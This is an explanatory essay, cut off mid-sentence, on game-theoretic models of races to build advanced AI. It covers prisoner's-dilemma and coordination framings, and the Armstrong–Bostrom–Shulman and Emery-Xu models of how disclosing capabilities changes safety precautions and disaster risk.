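# Why AI races with many participants are hard to predict, and how openness and other interventions can backfire

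## What an AI race is, and what it means for an intervention to backfire

An AI race is a contest among laboratories, firms or states to build powerful artificial intelligence. Each participant gains by being first or ahead, and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers have modeled such races mathematically since 2013. In several of these models, a measure that looks like a safeguard can increase the danger, because the participants adjust to the measure and then to one another.

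An AI race is defined by a reward for being ahead and a trade-off between speed and safety. The best-known early model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is built on both. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the trade-off very simply. Developers who follow safety procedures give up some of their payoff and advance at a speed of 1, while those who ignore them give up nothing and advance faster.

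Competition to release products quickly does not usually tempt companies to skip safety work, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the standard reasons. Buyers who can judge a product pay less for a dangerous one, a company that hurts people loses its reputation, and courts and regulators can penalize it. These checks are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and often its own developers cannot predict how it will fail. Much of the harm may fall on people who bought nothing, just as a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay in damages. A company under competitive pressure then spends less on safety than it would if it were certain of reaching the market first. An AI race differs from ordinary competition in degree, so an industry can slide into one gradually.

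Writers disagree about whether a race needs a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it does ("there is no GDP race") and accepts only one: a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead big enough to dominate everyone else. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. By this test, no race to AGI was under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, staff moved between the leading laboratories, and many developers published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a race can also be a perpetual struggle to stay ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which each firm's profits at every moment rise with its own capability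 and fall with its rival's, and neither ever wins outright. The wider definition is more useful for studying policy, since a firm can cut testing whether it is seeking dominance or protecting a small lead.

An AI race also differs from a build-up of existing weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies two dangers that AI shares with past arms races, being overtaken and stumbling into war, and a new one, that humans may lose control of the systems they build. A state that builds a hundred more missiles of a known type does not risk losing command of them by doing so. The winner of an AI race could lose control of its own system, and the resulting disaster could harm the losers too. The paper also notes that planes and missiles are easy to count but AI capabilities are not, so participants act on guesses about each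 other, which is one reason information is so important in the theory.

### Best responses and stable outcomes

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A participant's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the others do. For example, two laboratories, A and B, can each race, meaning develop at full speed, or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to set out the thinking of people who favour racing. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

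| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. A laboratory that stopped racing by itself would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is better for both but unstable, because either laboratory could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

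This can happen even when everyone sees the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives an example involving superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The US government believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. Building is the lower risk, so a government that cares about its own survival builds it.

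The central claim of *The Manhattan Trap*, though, is that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each side would rather abstain if the other did. Its payoffs are these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The original table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Here A's comes first, as before.) A now does best by matching B. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. This is a coordination problem in which the laboratories lack confidence in each other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed preferences of this kind in January 2026, when he said he thought he would advocate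 a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this remark.

Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A holds back once *q* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. *The Manhattan Trap* uses this reasoning to claim that checks on a rival could be far from perfect and still work. The threshold depends heavily on mutual restraint being worth 10. If it were worth only 3, A would have to think B more likely than not to hold back.

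Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to escape the prisoner's dilemma more cautiously. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, since a lead may not bring domination, and the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, since it makes catastrophe more likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is technically right, but with those numbers A never does worse by racing and does better whenever B races, so even the slightest doubt about B gives A reason to race. Trust can restrain the two laboratories only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. They also argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own, and their case depends on those benefits.

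### Why the same policy works in one race and fails in another

Verification lets each side check what the other is doing, through inspectors, satellite images or other means. It provides information but doesn't change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still races after seeing proof that B has stopped, because racing then earns A the payoff of 4. In the coordination problem, the same proof is enough for A to stop, because A prefers to stop if B does.

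Talk, by contrast, matters more in a coordination problem than in a prisoner's dilemma. A speech announcing that the country must win the AI race changes nobody's choice in a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone was racing anyway. In a coordination problem, it can persuade the other side that restraint won't last, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in roughly this way.

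Penalties change payoffs, but their effect on choices depends on their size. If we treat the numbers in the first table as real quantities and subtract a penalty from every payoff that comes from racing, a penalty below 1 changes no one's choice. A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which mutual restraint becomes stable but mutual racing remains stable too. The penalty must exceed 2 before holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator who set the penalty at 1.5 and sent no inspectors might see both laboratories keep racing and wrongly conclude that penalties are useless.

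Which game describes the real race depends mostly on how large the danger is compared with the prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm facing low risk keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, while a firm facing high risk wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* contrasts racing with pacing, or holding development to the speed at which safety advances (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026). In its model, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is when the hazard is high.

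*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the size of one state's lead over the other. It gives racing a 15% chance of catastrophe and varies how severe the catastrophe would be. Racing is most entrenched when the two states are nearly level. The model also includes a case that neither table above can represent, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to win. The paper stresses that states act on the severity they perceive, so two governments that interpret the evidence differently may be playing games with different payoffs.

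### Direct effects, responses and reversals

A policy can change the risk of disaster in two ways. Some of the change would happen even if every participant went on behaving as before. The rest comes from participants changing what they do. Write *R*(*policy*, *behaviour*) for the risk, and let a new policy replace an old one:

$$\underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{after})-R(\text{old},\text{before})}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{before})-R(\text{old},\text{before})}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{after})-R(\text{new},\text{before})}_{\text{response}}$$

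Suppose a laboratory discloses how advanced its unreleased system is. Outside experts examine the system and find flaws, which lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. But rivals learn that they are further behind than they thought and cut their testing, which raises the risk by 8 points. The net effect is an increase of 3 points, for example from 20% to 23%. This is a reversed effect, meaning that participants' responses to a policy move the outcome in the opposite direction to the one its designers intended.

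The response has to include the whole chain of adjustments. Suppose the rivals' first cut in testing adds 4 points of risk, but it alarms the other participants, whose own cuts add 2 points and provoke further cuts that add 1, with each round adding half as much as the last. The total is 8 points. An analyst who stopped after the first round would subtract 4 from the direct reduction of 5 and conclude that the disclosure had lowered risk by 1 point, when it had raised risk by 3. Modelers avoid this mistake by comparing the equilibrium before the policy with the equilibrium after it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium this way, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. In their model, knowledge of capabilities has no direct effect on whether a system is safe, so it changes the risk only through the teams' responses.

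Rivals' responses can also help a policy. If the rivals in the example had tested more carefully after reading about the flaws, the disclosure would have lowered the risk by more than its direct effect. A response can also weaken a policy without reversing its effect. If the cuts in testing had added 2 points, the policy would still have lowered the risk by 3, though this is less than its designers hoped.

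People use "backfire" for other disappointing results as well as reversed effects. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), quoted in *Reactionary rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the stock objections to reform into three theses. Perversity means that the reform worsens the problem it addresses, futility that it leaves the problem unchanged, and jeopardy that it endangers some earlier achievement. A reversed effect is a case of perversity. If the rivals' cuts had added exactly 5 points, or if nobody had read the disclosure, the policy would have been futile. Critics of the 2026 proposals to slow AI development, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. That harm to competition would be a case of jeopardy, and it could occur even if the policy reduced the risk of disaster as planned.

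Hirschman wanted to show that people make these arguments by reflex. The New York Review of Books sums up his finding about them as "hyperbolic, and often wrong". His warning applies here because anyone who dislikes a safety rule can tell a story in which rivals respond badly to it. Such a story establishes only that the response term exists. Claiming that the rule backfires also requires showing that the response term outweighs the direct effect.

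### Three things called openness

Openness is where the theory's reversals are most surprising, and where careless wording does the most damage, because the word covers three different things.

Capability disclosure is openness about how able or advanced each participant is, as when a laboratory publishes its test results or admits that it has an unreleased model a generation ahead. Visibility of restraint is how quickly and reliably participants can see that a rival has slowed down or stopped. Technology sharing gives rivals code, model weights, data or research that they can use. One of these can occur without another. An inspector could confirm that a rival's training run has stopped without learning how good its models are, and a firm could release the weights of last year's model while keeping silent about this year's.

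Openness can mean several different things in an AI race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that knowledge of capabilities can raise the danger, but they also suggest sharing technologies to build trust and make the race less fierce. The two claims are compatible because knowing about capabilities is different from sharing technologies. Transparency has a third meaning in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where it is how fast a firm detects that its rival has stopped.

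In practice, the three are hard to separate. Often the only way to tell that a rival has slowed down is to see how far it has got, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time. *The Manhattan Trap* also describes a transparency–security trade-off, borrowed from the study of arms control, in which monitoring close enough to prove that a state is keeping a treaty may also expose things the state needs to keep secret. A single "transparency" rule may therefore combine a measure that eases a race with one that intensifies it.

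The direct effect of such a rule is often fairly easy to guess. The response is harder to predict because it depends on payoffs, beliefs and rivalries that outsiders see poorly, and it can be larger than the direct effect. When can anyone know in advance whether a policy will help or harm?

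## A model in which knowing more makes the race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race simple enough to calculate exactly how careful rational teams would be when nobody knows any team's ability, when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. Only this knowledge differs between the three cases. In all of them, the teams share no technology and nobody monitors their restraint. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

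### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams independently draws a random capability *x*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0.4, a rival's safe win is 40% as bad as a disaster. Rivals who bear each other no ill will can still have a high *e* if the winner takes most of the prize. Roussel and colleagues use the same payoffs in their model of two states and call *e* the size of the winner's advantage.

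Full safety lowers every team's score by exactly one point, so *μ* measures how widely teams can differ in ability relative to that loss. At *μ* = 2, the most able team possible could take every precaution and still beat the least able team taking none. At *μ* = 0.5, it could no longer do so, and a mediocre team can take the lead by neglecting safety.

In equilibrium, a team's expected gain from cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε* equals its expected loss. The cut might win the team a race that it would otherwise have lost. Winning is worth *s* and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the team would gain *es*. If the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes its own system more dangerous by *ε*.

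### When nobody knows anyone's ability

With no information, all the teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A cut of *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,es=\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

with a ceiling of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) as long as *μ* is below *en*, and zero from there on. Two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 just reach full safety.

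### When each team knows only its own

A team that knows its own capability *x* can adjust its safety accordingly, so safety is now a function, *s*(*x*). Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams get higher scores, since a team whose capability hurt its chances would discard some of it. A team with capability *x* then wins if all its *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

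A small cut in safety now does more than it did before. Abler teams spend part of their advantage on precautions, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. If safety rises with capability at the rate *s*′, scores rise at the rate 1 − *s*′, and a cut of *ε* lets a team overtake rivals who are up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′) more capable. The gain and the loss are equal when

$$es\cdot\frac{(n-1)x^{n-2}}{(1-s')\mu^{n-1}}=\left(\frac{x}{\mu}\right)^{n-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad e(n-1)s=x(1-s').$$

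A straight line through the origin solves this equation. Putting *s* = *kx* into it gives *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1), and therefore

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again with a ceiling of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the overall risk is the average of 1 − *s*(*x*) over the likely capabilities of the best of *n* teams. Writing *K* for *en* − *e* + 1,

$$R_{\text{private}}=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)K} & \mu<K\\[2ex]\dfrac{K^{n}}{(n+1)\mu^{n}} & \mu\ge K.\end{cases}$$

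### When everyone knows everything

With public information, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, and suppose the leader chooses a safety level *s*. The second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

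$$(1-e)s\ge s-\Delta\quad\Leftrightarrow\quad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to try to win. This level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the leader's lead is at least *e*. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. The second team could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and it gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, so it would gain nothing by winning.

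The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). Averaging the leader's risk over all possible gaps gives

$$R_{\text{public}}=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \mu<e\\[2ex]1-\dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^{n}} & \mu\ge e.\end{cases}$$

Armstrong and colleagues present their results as formulas and graphs. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

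| Teams | *e* | *μ* | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 72.2% | 34.7% |

The first row shows the well-known result that two teams build a perfectly safe system when they know nothing about either team's ability, but run a one-in-three risk when each knows its own ability and a higher risk when each also knows the other's. With five teams, the risk rises in the same order, but the columns differ much less because even teams that know nothing about ability cut corners on safety.

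### Weak winners and close rivals

The two kinds of knowledge cause disasters in different races. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, so that under private information the winner's safety is half its capability and under public information it equals its lead. Here is the risk for three possible pairs of capabilities:

| Capabilities | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
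| 1.5 and 0.2 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 85% | 80% |

Under private information, a strong team is careful even if its rival is right behind it, because it knows only that it is strong and will probably win. It therefore has a lot to lose by making its own system dangerous. A weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by being reckless. Disasters happen mainly when the winner is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weaker.

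Under public information, high capability alone no longer prevents disaster. Disasters happen when the top two teams are close in capability, because the leader then takes few precautions. A team with a capability of 1.5 takes almost no precautions if its rival has 1.4, and every precaution if its rival has 0.2.

Disclosure raises the risk of disaster by the largest factor when *μ* is high, because close races are more common than races in which every team has low capability. With two teams and *μ* = 10, there is a 1% chance that both have a capability below 1, but a 19% chance that their capabilities are within 1 of each other. At *e* = 1, the risk of disaster in that race is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. In general, as *μ* grows, the risk falls in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ with private information but only in proportion to 1/*μ* with public information.

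In the formulas, the no-information case, where teams don't know even their own position, is never more dangerous than the other two, whatever the values of *n*, *e* and *μ*. A team with no information can't tell whether it is far behind or narrowly ahead. As far as it can tell, it has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so it always has some reason to keep its own system safe.

### Where the abstract goes too far

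Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give exceptions to the claim in their abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. In the last two rows of the first table, going from private to public information lowers the risk, by more than half in the last row.

Public information is safer than private information whenever *μ* is less than *e* and *e* is below 1, with any number of teams. In these races, comparing the two formulas comes down to comparing *K* with *ne*, and *K* is larger. At *e* = 1, public and private information are equally dangerous until *μ* passes 1. For two teams with *e* = 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous only when *μ* exceeds about 1.7. With *e* = 0.2, this happens at about 2.5, when both risks have fallen to roughly 8%. These results are calculated from the formulas.

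In the body of the paper, Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer when *μ* and *e* are both low. They suggest encouraging teams to share more then, and to keep what they know secret when capability or enmity is higher. The summary omits this exception. The abstract of the 2016 version keeps the general claim and adds only the condition that the results persist in more realistic models. Bostrom was more tentative in a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he lists source code, science and "possibly capability" as things whose disclosure could intensify competition.

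The last row is not a strong argument for disclosure, though, because its 72.2% is peculiar. These two teams hardly mind losing, since a rival's success is worth 0.8 to them, yet nearly three races in four end in disaster. As the enmity *e* approaches 0, the private risk falls only to 66.7%, while the risks in the other two columns fall to zero. The limit for private risk is above zero for every value of *μ*. It is 1 − *nμ*/(*n* + 1) if *μ* is at most 1, and 1/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) if *μ* is larger.

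Knowing more makes the race more dangerous because the teams' scores bunch together. With *e* = 0.2 and two teams, each team devotes five-sixths of its capability to safety, so scores range only from 0 to 0.083, while capabilities range from 0 to 0.5. Cutting safety by 0.01 therefore raises a team's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, compared with 2 points when neither team knows anything. Even a slight preference for winning can then justify a cut.

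Even a team that barely cares who wins can do worse by taking more care, because it then loses some races to more careless rivals. Suppose such a team has a capability of 0.4. In equilibrium its safety level is 0.33, and it wins four times out of five. If it raised its safety level by 0.02, rivals with capabilities as low as 0.28 would beat it, and the weakest of those have a safety level of only 0.23. The team's expected payoff would drop from 0.327 to 0.312.

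The teams also wouldn't stay at full safety if they started there. A team with a capability below 0.2 would cut safety first, because it rarely wins and so has little to lose. Slightly stronger teams would then be overtaken and cut safety too, and so on up the range. If *e* were exactly 0, no team would have a reason to start cutting, and full safety for every team would be stable. Real organizations are unlikely to behave so differently at an enmity of 0 and an enmity of 0.01. The reversal in the last row shows that the abstract's claim doesn't always hold, but the size of the improvement depends on teams responding to very small differences in score.

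### An information hazard

The race model illustrates what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious examples are technical details that could help someone cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the race model, the harm arises because information changes what the teams find worthwhile to do, even though it doesn't teach them how to build anything.

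The closest entry in Bostrom's catalogue is the "unveiling hazard", the danger of removing shared ignorance on which a useful arrangement depends. His main example is insurance. People pay premiums because they don't know who will fall ill, and the lucky subsidize the unlucky. If everybody learned in advance who would need treatment, the healthy would have no reason to buy cover and nobody would sell it to the sick. The market could collapse even though the information was accurate and everyone had it. Bostrom also notes that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may cooperate while they don't know which round is the last, and stop once they find out.

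The observation that information can have negative value when people respond to one another is older still. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits it to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and adds that ignorance can be hard to preserve even when it would be better. It describes a game in which an AI tries to help a defender against an attacker, and the defender does worse because the AI is well informed. The problem would be solved if the AI could credibly promise to stay silent, but the attacker can't believe such a promise because the AI has an incentive to disclose the facts once it has seen them.

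None of this makes secrecy a good general policy. Bostrom was listing ways knowledge can do harm, and he says he isn't estimating how common they are or how they compare with the benefits. Rendall and colleagues, who still cite the race model in 2026, count secrecy among the downsides of racing because it makes public debate about the dangers harder. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

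People can also apply the result to the wrong kind of secrecy. When *A model of AI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced the 2013 report, one commenter was pleased to have something to show people who complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was too secretive. But the model is about knowing how capable the teams are, so it has no bearing on whether an institute should publish its research, which would be technology sharing. It also compares races in which every capability is hidden with races in which every capability is known, so it doesn't show whether a single laboratory should publish its own test results.

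### Which premises matter

The safest case, in which teams don't know their own ability, is the hardest to find in reality. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in a footnote, arguing that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead there, so they were effectively ignorant of their own ability. That was a fair description of 2013, but it fits less well once teams have working systems whose progress they can measure. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat the case as a lower bound on what states know, and say that the private case more closely resembles real races, which often involve closely guarded secrets. The practical choice is then between private and public information, and which is safer in the model depends on *e* and *μ*.

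Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, at the same time as the others. A LessWrong commenter wondered what would happen over several rounds, since each round's decisions could expose what the teams believed about their capabilities and the risks. The lack of later rounds seems a serious gap, because a race that began with private information would drift toward public information whatever anyone decided about disclosure, and teams might become much more careful as the danger came closer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh use an arrangement between private and public information, in which a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

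The same commenter offered a bank run as a distant analogy. Depositors either leave their money alone or all rush to withdraw it, and the AI equivalent would be a race in which either every team is careful or every team hurries. This is the coordination problem from *The Manhattan Trap*, and the 2013 model can't represent it. Armstrong and colleagues derive a single equilibrium for each state of knowledge, so trust can't move the teams to a second, safer one. They say that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but the model doesn't include such agreements.

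Enmity in the model is a fixed number that is the same for everyone. Real rivals may feel very differently about each other, and those feelings may change the effect of a close race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately adversarial, or if the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

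Policy can also change enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by every developer to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity. Suppose developers pledge half the prize and regard the donated money as only 20% as bad as a disaster. In the paper's formula, *e* falls from 1 to 0.56, and for two teams with public information and *μ* = 2, the risk drops from 41.7% to about 25%. Bova and colleagues also find that firms often have more such agreements worth joining once they know each other's capabilities. Disclosure could therefore make an unregulated race more dangerous but also make it easier to reach an agreement that calms the race.

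Some commenters thought the payoffs left out too much. One pointed out that skimping on safety saves money but a reputation for accidents is damaging, and asked why anyone would model only the first effect. He suspected that the choice of parameters had determined the conclusion. Others replied that concern for reputation restrains many people but not all, and that the powerful can protect their reputations by hiding the truth, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. The objection has some force, since a careless team could lose customers or staff over smaller accidents before it reached the finish, and the model has no such accidents. The objection is weaker for the final disaster, because the winner in the model already loses everything in that case, and teams take the risk knowing this.

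Another commenter worried that nobody understands which precautions are needed. In the model, teams choose their safety level *s* directly, and a team that sets it to 1 can be certain that nothing will go wrong. Rendall and colleagues note that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. One reader suspected that the zero risk in the safest case was only an approximation, but it is exact, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that full safety exists and that a team can reach it by giving up one point of score. They do drop very small terms in their derivation, but only to find the point at which a tiny cut in safety brings no advantage.

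A bigger problem is that only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, so the losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome. In the public case, those precautions can be very weak. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who recover the 2013 result as a special case of their own model, the second team's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's. At *e* = 1, the second team takes no precautions, so disaster would be certain if it went on to finish its system.

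Emery-Xu and colleagues also work out what happens if the loser's precautions count toward overall safety. The safest race in the first table has two ignorant teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If winner and loser contribute equally to safety in that race, each team bears only half the consequences of its own carelessness if it wins, and it doesn't care about the outcome if it loses. In their formula, with luck removed, equilibrium safety falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* goes further and treats research itself as a danger to everyone, whoever is ahead.

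The remaining rule is that the highest score always wins. Under this rule, two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 become very reckless when they know each other's capabilities, because even the smallest extra cut in safety would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the rule a "strong assumption". When they allow a team with a lower score to win by luck, the 2013 finding, which *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls "the information hazard result", no longer holds in general.

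## When public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues change the 2013 race model so that the side with the lower score can win through luck. Their article, which appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* online in 2023 and in print in 2024, models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon. They conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Their account of how disclosure affects rivals is useful, but this conclusion relies on a formula that seems to contain a mistake.

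### How luck enters the race

Capabilities, safety levels, enmity and payoffs work as before. A state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level, *x* − *s*. State *i* now beats state *j* with probability

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-m(k_i-k_j)\right]}.$$

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, whatever the states do. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the better performance becomes certain to win, as in 2013. In between, a lead in performance gives these chances of winning:

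| *m* | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |

Abandoning every precaution still adds one point of performance. At *m* = 1, this would raise a state's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 73%. At *m* = 10, the state could get the same 73% chance by cutting its safety level by only 0.1. States are therefore much more tempted to cut safety in a decisive race.

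Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, because the better-funded side may search in the wrong place. They expect it to be high when the route is well known, for instance when a technology is a new version of an existing one. In AI, *m* would be high if success took only larger training runs with familiar methods, and low if it took a new idea that might occur to anyone.

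### Far apart or neck and neck

When two states disclose their capabilities, they learn how far apart they are. As in the 2013 model, this lowers the risk if the gap is wide and raises it if the gap is narrow.

Luck changes both effects. Take two states with *e* = 1 that know each other's capabilities, and let *p* be one state's chance of winning. A small cut in safety of *ε* raises that chance by *mp*(1 − *p*)*ε*, and each extra win is worth *s*. The cut also makes the state's system more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *pε*. The gain and the loss are equal when

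$$s=\frac{1}{m(1-p)},$$

with a ceiling of 1. Two equally capable states each have *p* = 1/2, so they choose a safety level of 2/*m*. For other values of enmity, the level is 2/(*em*). Halving the decisiveness of the race doubles the precautions that equal rivals take, until they reach full safety.

Solving these conditions for two pairs of capabilities from the 2013 model gives the following risks of disaster under public information:

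| Capabilities | *m* unlimited | *m* = 10 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 90% | 79% | 59% | 2% |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 6% |

Luck makes the close race much safer but the lopsided race slightly more dangerous. At *m* = 5, the leader in the lopsided race takes every precaution. The laggard takes few, with a safety level of about 0.22, and still wins 7% of the time. At *m* = 1, the states in both races take every precaution, because skipping any barely improves a state's chances of winning.

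Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the companion model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wider gap in capabilities reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind could therefore increase the risk.

### The published results

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the risk rises with decisiveness (*m*) under no information and private information, except where the risk is zero. Under public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when *m* is unlimited than when *m* is close to zero. In their simulations of that case, the risk rises steeply with *m*, then falls slightly once *m* passes 20. They also find that states with no information are never in more danger than states that each know only their own capability.

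Whether public or private information is safer depends on *m*. In the main graph, where *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and riskier when *m* is above 6.

They explain the switch by how quickly states become careful again as *m* falls. Under public information, most of the danger comes from close rivals. Each has a roughly even chance of winning, so a change in performance makes the most difference. Cutting precautions by *ε* raises that chance by about *mε*/4, so the temptation to cut them shrinks in proportion to *m*. The leader takes more precautions, and its rival responds by doing the same. Under private information, a state doesn't know whether its rival is close. It expects a typical opponent to be far enough ahead or behind that a modest fall in *m* hardly changes the odds. Weak states therefore keep taking risks, and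 at the lower *m* they win more often by luck.

The graph uses *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, values at which Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the same 49.5% risk of disaster under private and public information. A label on the graph in Emery-Xu and colleagues' August 2023 draft marks this equality. The graph therefore can't show whether luck would reverse the ranking where private information starts out much safer.

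The article also contains an algebraic slip about unlimited decisiveness. It gives a threshold for *μ* above which public information is riskier, but it cubes a term that should be squared. For two teams, the 2013 formulas give

$$\mu>\frac{(1+e)^2+e^2}{3e}\qquad\text{when }\mu\ge 1+e.$$

At *e* = 0.5, the correct threshold is about 1.67, while the published one is about 2.42. This error makes disclosure look safe in some races where it isn't.

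### A problem with the private-information formula

A more serious problem affects the switch at *m* = 6. For private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the safety level

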